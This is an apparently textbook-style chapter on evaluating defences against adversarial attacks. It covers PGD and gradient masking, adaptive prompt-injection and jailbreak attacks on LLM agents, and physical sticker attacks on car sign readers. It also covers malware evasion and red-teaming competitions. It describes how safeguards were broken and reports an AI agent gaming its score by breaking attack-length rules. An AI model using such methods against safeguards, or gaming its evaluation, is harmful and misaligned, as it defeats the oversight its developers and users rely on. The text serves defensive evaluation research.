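Most defences have no proof of robustness. The network may be too large for a verifier, or nobody may know how to describe the perturbation set in a form a verifier can use. The evaluator then has to search for harmful inputs. A poor search can miss many of them, so accuracy under attack can be far higher than robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

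The usual search for images is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The attacker chooses a *loss*, a number that rises as the model moves towards a wrong answer, and changes the input in small steps that increase it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write each step as

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · g)

where α is the step size and g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the ℓ∞ norm, g is +1 for each feature that the attacker should increase and −1 for each one that the attacker should decrease. The attack runs as follows.

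1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every feature.
3. Move every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat until the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

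The small network from the previous section has a margin of 0.3 at the input (0.6, 0.2) and fails once the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.15. Suppose the attacker can change each by up to ε = 0.16. Near this input the margin is 2x₁ − 0.9, so an attacker following the gradient lowers x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. With steps of 0.04, x₁ goes to 0.56, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.44, and the margin falls to 0.22, 0.14, 0.06 and −0.02, so the fourth step succeeds. A fifth would take x₁ to 0.40, outside the perturbation set, and the projection would return it to 0.44. A single step of 0.16 would also have found the attack.

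Random search does much worse. Only values of x₁ below 0.45 are harmful, and the permitted range runs from 0.44 to 0.76, so a uniform random change succeeds about 3% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after twenty random tries would have a 53% chance of finding no harmful change and reporting that the network had withstood the attack.

The gap widens with the number of features. If a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small image, with weights of equal size, the worst permitted change pushes every number in the harmful direction. In a random change, most of the pushes cancel out, and the typical effect on the score is only 1/96 of the worst case. A model's resistance to random noise is therefore very weak evidence that it can resist an attacker.

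### Why a failed search is hard to interpret

If PGD failed to find a harmful input in the small network, that would show that none exists, because the margin is a convex function. Its only dip is the one at its lowest level, so a search that keeps going downhill in small enough steps will reach that level. The loss of a deep network has many dips, and PGD can stop in one that contains no harmful input while another nearby does. It may also run out of steps.

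Tramèr and colleagues found that many developers had attacked their defences using a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have maximised it without changing the model's answer. Other developers attacked only part of their defence or made mistakes in the attack code. All these faults inflate the reported robustness.

### Gradient masking

Suppose a developer defends the small network by rounding both inputs to the nearest tenth before they enter the network. At ε = 0.16, the harmful inputs are the same as before. Any x₁ below 0.45 now rounds to 0.4, which gives a margin of −0.1. But PGD fails to find these inputs, because a tiny change to x₁ almost never changes the rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD stays where it started.

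Some developers have masked gradients on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues describe k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then switch different units on and off, and the prediction changes so erratically that the gradient contains no useful information.

There are several ways around a masked gradient.

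- The attacker can run the defence as it is but compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent. In the small network the gradient is then 2 again, and the fourth step reaches 0.44 as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this method in 2018 under the name *backward pass differentiable approximation*.
- If the defence changes the input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
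- The attacker can do without gradients and compare outputs at points further apart. Between x₁ = 0.6 and x₁ = 0.5, the margin of the rounded network falls from 0.3 to 0.1, which shows the way.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods to break published image defences whose robustness came from masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues report that developers tested almost no defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether the newer defences were any better.

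They chose thirteen defences accepted at one of three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Where they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. The attacker knew the architecture and the weights, as each developer's claim allowed, and had to stay within the distance for which the developer had claimed robustness. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published figure, and most of the defences added no robustness.

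The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. A common fault was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed. The sample was not random, but they reported every defence they had initially selected, so they did not pick the failures afterwards. If the sample had been random, the result would be hard to reconcile with a true failure rate below about 80%. The result is good evidence that a defence's survival of its developer's own adaptive attack meant little in 2020.

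Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only *adversarial training* and its variants had so far withstood later attacks. In this method, the developer computes new attacks against the model throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly.

### AutoAttack

If developers often attack their own defences badly, one remedy is to give everyone the same strong attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) is a fixed suite of attacks that an evaluator can run without tuning. It includes versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and a random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as surviving only if every attack in the suite fails on it.

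Different attacks can give very different results on the same model. Zimmermann and colleagues ran three attacks on a defence by Mustafa and others. The model's accuracy was 32.32% under the developers' original PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoAttack's version of PGD and 0.71% under FAB. An evaluator who used only PGD, in either version, would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

Unlike a static test set, AutoAttack computes new attacks for each model, but it isn't adaptive because it follows the same procedure whatever the defence. If a developer adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, for example, the standard suite includes no method for evading it. A low score under AutoAttack is therefore enough to discredit a claim of robustness, but after a high score, the evaluator still has to design an attack for the particular defence.

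### Defences for language models

PGD is hard to apply to text because an attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount, such as 0.04. Gradient methods for language models instead have to test many possible replacements at each step. One well-known method, GCG, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Partly because these methods need so much computation, many developers relied instead on static test sets of attacks that had worked on earlier models.

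Two re-evaluations in 2025 showed how misleading this was. In one of them, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for agents and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. The attacker's access ranged from the full weights to the final output alone, but the attacker always had plenty of computing power. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work, usually either a search in which one language model rewrites the most promising attempts, or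 a language model they trained to attack by reinforcement learning.

For ten of the twelve defences, the best reported attack success rate was 90% or more, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. The exceptions were PIGuard, at 71%, and Data Sentinel, where the attacker made the model perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy. Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures may not be comparable between defences, because they followed each developer's own test procedure.

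Some of their data does allow a comparison of defences, because they ran the same search, with at most 800 queries per case, against several defences in AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a simulated environment where an agent uses tools such as email and chat and may read injected instructions.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
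|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
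| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The static attack succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, both with each defence tested and without any. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model. A developer who tested only with the static attack could therefore have reported perfect security with any defence or none.

Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to help GPT-5 Mini at this budget, since they reduce the search's success rate from 75% to just under 50%. This is weak evidence, because Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per case and found that its results varied a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget to break these combinations too.

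Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. Their results on the twelve defences are therefore strong evidence against filters, special prompts and training on known attacks, but not against restrictions on what an agent can do.

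A successful attack on a language model also needs more checking than one on an image classifier, because the evaluator has to judge whether the output achieved the attacker's goal. In one test, the attacking model learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, without exposing a real weakness. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Automated and human attackers

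Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo. They had run their automated search on 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of the 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries.

This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two participants did worse than the search. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

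So the search did about as well as a committed individual, but it found no attack in nearly a third of the scenarios where one existed. Anyone who had relied on it alone would have wrongly counted those scenarios as secure. For image classifiers, by contrast, Nasr and colleagues note that simple programs have long broken defences far more effectively than people could by hand.

### What happens when the attacker can try again

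"Adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to prompt injection, distinguishes "defense-adaptive" attacks from "iterative-adaptive" ones, which revise the injected text from one query to the next. Here, "adaptive" refers only to the first kind, because an attacker can learn from failed attempts without knowing anything about the defence.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When the attacker had MELON's paper and implementation, the rate rose to 95%.

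*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees how the defender responded in earlier ones, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, and each of the nine pairings of attacker and defender played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests.

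If only the first round counted, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds, the success rates in the full paper were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended.

A separate test on three scenarios shows that the attackers learned from their earlier attempts. Attackers who could see those attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who could not won none of 36 with the same number of attempts. The earlier figures alone don't show learning, because fifteen independent attempts that each succeed 1% of the time would produce at least one success in about 14% of contests.

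Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs, which worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten but in only 12% against the other two models. This helps to explain why static test sets are so unreliable. Attacks found against one target mostly fail on another, which may be just as vulnerable to different attacks.

The benchmark could understate or overstate how often attacks would succeed. The attackers are language models that sometimes refuse to attack, so a determined person might do better. The defender doesn't remember earlier rounds, which helps the attacker. In a test on three scenarios, giving the defender that memory reduced the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%.

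### Showing that an attack was strong enough

An evaluator whose attack fails can try to show that the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. A simple check is to remove the limit on the size of the change. Some change must then produce a wrong answer, so an attack that still fails is faulty. PGD on the rounded network fails this check, because the gradient stays at zero however large ε is.

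Pintor and colleagues (2021) developed indicators of attack failure, which are measurements taken while a gradient attack runs that can reveal problems such as vanished gradients. These indicators detect only the symptoms that somebody thought to measure. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore proposed an active test, in which the evaluator plants a harmful input and checks whether the attack finds it.

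1. Take a test image and draw random points well inside its perturbation set, and others on the edge of the set.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the inner points from the edge points.
3. Check that the new classifier labels all these points correctly. Every edge point is then a permitted change that alters the answer.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds a harmful input.

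The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also run a random search with a similar number of tries, because a test that random search can pass is too easy. The network used in the test keeps whatever hindered the attack in the original network, so if a rounding layer defeated the attack there, the attack would fail the test too.

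They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences and flagged eleven. Nobody had yet broken two of the eleven.

- For a defence by Sarkar and others, the attack scored 0.04. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score was 1.0 and accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
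- A defence by Yang and others relied on a detector, which the original attack had ignored. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the label the model had predicted rather than the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because its planted classifier makes no mistakes. In the other, the test was so easy that random search passed it more than 75% of the time.

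All thirteen evaluations were bad, so the eleven that failed the test show how often it catches a bad evaluation, but not how often it would flag a good one. False alarms may well occur, since four of the improved attacks also failed the test although they had broken their defences. Passing the test is best treated as a minimum requirement.

The test in this form works only on a classifier with a suitable last layer. For an agent, a weaker check is to run the same attack without the defence, as in the first row of the table above. The search succeeded in every case on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it clearly works on that model. It failed in a quarter of cases on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so a similar number of failures with a defence in place would be very little evidence that the defence works.

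A more ambitious kind of attack comes with a proof of success. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) attack an image classifier that they can only query. They train a small copy on the classifier's answers to images near the target, find a harmful input for the copy, and try it on the classifier. If it fails, they add it to the copy's training data, shrink the search region and repeat. They prove that this finds a harmful input for the classifier within a fixed number of rounds, under assumptions about the copy that they call mild.

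No procedure can find a harmful input where none exists, so the assumptions cannot all hold at a robust input. If the attack reaches its limit without success, at least one assumption failed. The input may be robust, but the copy may also have been bad. The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing that a model is vulnerable than for showing that it is safe.

### Automating adaptive attacks

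Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because none of their strategies would have worked on all thirteen defences. Language models that write and run code have made that conclusion less certain.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started with more than 30 published attack methods, wrote new attack algorithms, tested them and used the results to write better ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best existing method got past the model 47.5% of the time, and the best algorithms from two independent runs did so 75% and 80% of the time.

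The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker could see the model's weights and had to make it print a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithm succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. Making a model print a word is easier than making an agent send money or leak a file.

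Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse when it started with only one published method and internet access than when it had the full collection. In one run it began to game the score by using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This did not help on the unseen cases, which shows why the evaluator needs to hold some cases back.

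The Meta-SecAlign result doesn't contradict Tramèr and colleagues, because the agents had developed a better general-purpose attack using unrelated models, without reference to the defence. The result on the safety filter comes closer to an automated adaptive attack, since the agents worked directly against the target. *Claudini* also cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others, AutoAdvExBench, in which agents had to break image defences on their own. The best agents succeeded against 75% of defences written as exercises but only 21% of those from real research. Those agents are now old, so the 21% is a poor guide to what current ones could do.

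*Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least have to survive attacks of this kind. That seems reasonable, since the attacks take little effort compared with weeks of expert work. But people still chose the target, the loss and the budget in these experiments, and stepped in when an agent cheated, so survival shows only that a defence withstood the attacks under those conditions.

### Ranking defences at a stated budget

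A common complaint about adaptive testing is that it never ends, because a critic can ask for another attack however many have failed. Nasr and colleagues more or less accept this. They write that an evaluation can't prove a defence robust, and that its purpose is to try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

The usual reply is that a test can rank defences without proving any of them secure. If the evaluator tests every defence against the same attacker with the same budget, the one that lets the fewest attacks through is the best at that budget. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that works this way. The attacker is a language model that proposes an injected text, receives its success rate, infers what kind of defence is probably in place and tries again, for six rounds. It has no access to the agent's internals or the identity of the defence.

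On agents that used GPT-4o mini, PIGuard beat DRIFT, which restricts the agent's use of tools, against a static attack, but the ranking reversed when the attacker could learn. PIGuard let through 0.0% of the static attacks and DRIFT let through 2.6%. After the attacker had six rounds to learn, the rates were 28.0% for PIGuard and 6.4% for DRIFT.

Even when the budget is stated, the ranking of defences can depend on which attack is used. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier attack methods the same number of runs as their own. The best of the earlier methods succeeded in 18.1% of cases against PIGuard and 5.7% against another filter, DataFilter, which makes DataFilter look much better. Their own attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases against PIGuard and 33.4% against DataFilter, which puts PIGuard slightly ahead. One of the earlier methods did better than theirs against DRIFT, so no single attack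 was strongest against every defence. An evaluator should therefore use several attacks, rank each defence by the strongest attack against it, and put little weight on small differences.

The attacks also have to suit each defence equally well. *APEX* (2026) optimised every attack separately against each defence before measuring it. This is much fairer than optimising against one defence and reusing the result on the rest, given how badly Jain and colleagues' replayed attacks transferred between models.

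Attack budgets from different papers are rarely comparable. *AttriGuard* (2026) allows 200 evaluations per case and tells the attacker how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues allow 800 queries and, for filters, reveal the filter's confidence. One of Ma and colleagues' six rounds tries the same text on several user requests, so it uses more than one query. PIGuard's 28.0% in their test and 71% in Nasr and colleagues' also come from different underlying models, and neither is a correction of the other.

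A ranking by attack success doesn't show how much each defence hinders honest users. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard prevented the agent from completing between a quarter and a half of the tasks it could otherwise do. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points and held the attacker's success rate to 7.7% on GPT-4o mini. Progent would be the better choice for many users, even though another defence stops more attacks.

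The value of a ranking at a small budget depends on whether the attacker has to stay within that budget. An attacker who can download the defence can test attacks on a private copy for as long as necessary and send only the one that works. Nasr and colleagues have this attacker in mind when they say that a defence offers no true security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. If the defence runs only on a company's servers and the company watches for repeated attempts, each failure raises the attacker's risk of being caught, and a defence that survives 200 attempts may be worth having.

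Evaluators can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, much as Biggio and colleagues plotted it against the number of changed words. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, as Jain and colleagues' was after 15 rounds, the test was too short to show where the rate would settle. A flat curve is more encouraging, but a different method of attack may still succeed. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and people still found attacks in every scenario where it had failed.

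## Experiment: tests on real systems and with human attackers

A simulation includes only the parts of the system that the evaluator modelled and the attacks they thought of. Testing the real system adds the missing parts, and inviting other people to attack it can add attacks the evaluator missed. Either can greatly change the result, and not always in the same direction.

An attack that works on a stored picture can fail at several points in a real system. Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign so that cars won't detect the sign. A printer has to reproduce the sticker's colours, and the car's camera photographs the sign from a changing distance in whatever light there is. The car's software may crop or compress each frame before passing it to the model, and may combine the model's output with earlier ones. Even if the software misses the sign, the driver may notice it.

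Tests on real systems produce less evidence than simulated attacks, and the evidence is messier. An evaluator can attack 10,000 stored images and later repeat the run exactly, while an afternoon of road testing yields a few dozen passes, in changing light and at a safe speed. Attacking a company's live service without permission may be illegal, and the company may change the service before anyone can repeat the test.

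### Hiding road signs from commercial cars

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs and displays them to the driver. Researchers have printed stickers and posters that defeat sign-reading models in two ways. A *hiding attack* stops the model from detecting a real sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it detect a false one.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found six earlier works that had demonstrated such attacks with printed material. Only two had tested a commercial car, each using a single model. Wang and colleagues tried three of the hiding attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) on four cars.

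1. They rebuilt the attacks from the published descriptions, because nobody had released the code. Two of the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the originals in the original settings, and SIB did better (84.5% against 60.5%).
2. They computed each attack against two public detection models, since outsiders cannot inspect the models in the cars. This gave six altered stop signs and six altered signs for a limit of 25 miles an hour.
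3. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which made 30 combinations of car and altered sign.
4. They drove each car past each sign three times and recorded whether it displayed the sign when the driver needed it.

Every car displayed every unaltered sign. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models other than the one used to compute the attack. The earlier researchers also demonstrated their attacks with printed signs, so the drop is probably due more to the cars' models and software than to the printing or the light.

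| Attack | Success reported in the original paper | Wang and colleagues' re-test on six research models, average over frames | The same re-test, allowing for sign memory | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

The reported rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had by far the highest rate but never succeeded in these tests, although its developers had reported success on one unnamed commercial car. RP₂ had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from one popular car every time.

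### Why success per frame is misleading

Wang and colleagues discovered during the tests that some cars keep responding to a sign after it is removed, and the fourth column of the table accounts for this. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

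This makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Divide the approach to the sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect the sign and store it. If the car can detect a sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to store a detection, then m = d/(v · t). Let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, which happens with probability

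f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so its probability is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If both attacks have a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds overall about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%. The usual measure, which averages over frames, gives 50% for both.

Allowing for sign memory changes which attack looks more dangerous on real data. When the attacker knew the model, the hiding version of SIB succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing version. After the correction, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing, so a manufacturer who looked only at averages over frames would have worked on the wrong defence.

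The formulas treat the stretches as independent. But a sticker that works at 20 metres probably also works at 15, so the product may underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed.

Sign memory explains only part of the low success rate on the cars. The re-test in the table used stop signs, and its average after the correction is 12.6%. The rate on the cars was similar, at 17% (two of 12 stop-sign combinations), but it comes from the only two cars that read stop signs. Both successful attacks were on the car with sign memory, while the car without it resisted all six. The cars' detection models must therefore differ from the research models, and from each other, in ways that nobody outside the manufacturers can see.

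### What the car test could not control

For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of an empty car park. The low speed probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it. The sticker then has to work for 18 one-second stretches in a row at 5 miles an hour, but only three at 30. If it has a 90% chance of working in each stretch, it hides the sign on about 15% of the slow passes and 73% of the fast ones.

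More runs would have been hard to arrange. Three runs with each sign took more than two hours per car, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely. More runs might not have helped much either, because all three agreed for every combination of car and sign. The effective sample size is four cars. Wang and colleagues say their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

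They also agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which. This was reasonable, because they had found a flaw in a car that people were driving, but it means nobody else can check the result on the same model.

An older experiment had the opposite outcome. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The two results are compatible because the 2019 attack targeted how the car classifies speed-limit signs rather than hiding signs from it. Fooling one car proves that an attack is possible, but the history of FTE suggests that it is little evidence about other cars.

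### Changed features and working programs

An attacker can change any pixel in an image and still have a valid image, but changing a program can break it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that writes to a file. If the attacker replaces the write instruction with a read instruction, the program no longer does its job, and changing an arbitrary byte may make it crash. Network packets must also keep a valid structure.

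Many simulated attacks on security software avoid this problem because the evaluator doesn't modify a program. The classifier works on a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses it contains, and the evaluator changes only that list. Let z be a program and φ(z) = x its list of features. The simulated attack finds a change δ such that the classifier accepts x + δ. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that a real attacker needs a working program z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, which may not exist.

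They name four conditions that a real attack has to meet.

- The attacker must have a way to make the change. It is often practical to add code to a finished program but not to remove any.
- The altered program must still do what the attacker wants. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the evaluator has to check this with a set of tests.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
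- The change must survive ordinary processing, such as a tool that deletes unused code before the classifier examines the program.

Meeting these conditions usually changes other features too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call *side-effect features*. Suppose a classifier blocks any app that scores above zero, and a malicious app scores 1.0. A feature common in harmless apps has a weight of −1.2, so a simulated attack that adds it to the app's feature list lowers the score to −0.2 and succeeds. But the code that produces this feature also needs two libraries, with weights of 0.15 and 0.2, so the real app scores 0.15 and stays blocked. Libraries with negative weights would have helped the attacker instead.

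Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some change to the feature list succeeds within real-world limits, so an evaluator who shows that no such change works has also ruled out real attacks. But an attacker must also be able to turn a successful change into a real program, so feature-list simulations that respect the right limits tend to overstate the threat.

They can also understate it if the limits are too tight. Some evaluators borrow a rule from image research and cap the number of features that may change. The cap makes sense for a picture that has to look the same to a person, but a malware author can add hundreds of features if nobody notices them.

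To show that the conditions can be met, Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. The attack only adds code, so the malicious part stays intact. Using 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded both DREBIN, a leading research classifier at the time, and a version hardened against such attacks. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average.

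This is still a simulation by the definitions used here, because the targets were research classifiers and the attacker knew everything about them. But it is much stronger evidence than a changed feature list, because the output is an app. Commercial products have had similar problems. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues cite a July 2019 attack on the neural network in Cylance's antivirus software.

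### How often industrial studies reach real equipment

Factories, power grids and water plants use machine learning to detect intrusions and faults, and an attack there can do physical damage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026) reviewed 50 studies of attacks and defences in these settings. They conclude that few of the studies tested anything in a real industrial environment. Only one reported a physical timing measurement, for an attack that took 0.093 seconds to update and could change a motor's speed within a range of 100 to 280 revolutions per minute.

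The assumptions about attackers were also often unrealistic. Of the 28 studies that examined attacks, 14 considered only attackers with full access to the model, six considered only attackers with no inside access, and five assumed partial knowledge. The other three covered more than one case. Outsiders rarely have full access to the model in a working plant, so Alsaidlani and colleagues treat the full-access results as a theoretical upper limit on vulnerability. The most extreme of these results is a fall in accuracy from 98.7% to 0.03%.

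In a more realistic study from the review, researchers attacked an intrusion detector on a test bench where a real Siemens controller ran a simulated set of water tanks. The altered packets had to follow the industrial protocol, keep every value within its legal range and remain harmful. Under these constraints, one attack method evaded the detector in 21% of cases for packets that injected false data, 81% for packets that misused the controller's functions, and 100% for packets that only gathered information. Some of the attacks made the water level surge or shut the controller down.

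This range is more useful to a plant operator than a single figure from stored data. The detector failed completely against reconnaissance but caught most of the false data. Checking whether the packets that got through had any effect required a controller.

The review may undercount hardware tests because it favoured journal articles, and security researchers publish much of their work at conferences, as Wang and colleagues did. But even a large correction for this would leave tests on real equipment in the minority.

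### Bug bounties and public competitions

For language models, the attacker is usually the hardest thing to simulate, so developers pay outsiders to attack their models. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. A *red-teaming competition* gives participants a few weeks to attack a fixed set of targets, with prizes for the best results.

A competition is better than a bounty for measurement because the organisers can record failed attempts, while a bounty often produces only reports of successful ones. If no reports arrive for a month, the product may be secure, or nobody may have tried very hard.

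In the competitions described here, independent people attacked real models, but the mailboxes, shops and medical records around the models were simulated. The results are therefore better evidence about what human attackers can do than about how well the other safeguards in a deployed product work.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes handled difficult appeals. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, including repeated successes against every model.

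Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they wrote to the agent directly, but in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read, such as a web page or a log file. An evaluator who tested only the chat window would have missed the more successful route of attack.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with 10 to 100 attacks per scenario most models failed in nearly all of them. These attacks transferred much better than the automated ones that Jain and colleagues replayed, perhaps because the organisers could choose the best from tens of thousands. A static test set of these attacks was very hard for models in 2025, but developers who have it can train against it.

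In most scenarios of a more recent competition, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also gave no sign of it in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) justifies this added requirement by pointing out that people usually read only the final answer. In one scenario, the attack succeeded if the agent marked an email about an urgent deadline as read and left it out of its summary. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer in place of a real user.

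The competition had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, with $40,000 in prizes. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these rates may not apply to the models as people normally use them. The developers have since replaced most of the models.

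The lower rates do not show that agents became safer between the two competitions. The newer one required concealment and allowed the agent only one turn. Dziemian and colleagues also calculate its success rate differently, dividing by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of their attempts, and the successes amount to 12.8% of that number. The overall rate in the 2025 competition was 12.7% of sessions, but only about 3.4% of attempts.

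In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the participants together found attacks that the automated search had missed, even though their task was harder because an attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's original request. Simulation therefore understated the danger here, although it had overstated the danger of most stickers on road signs.

### When nobody breaks the defence

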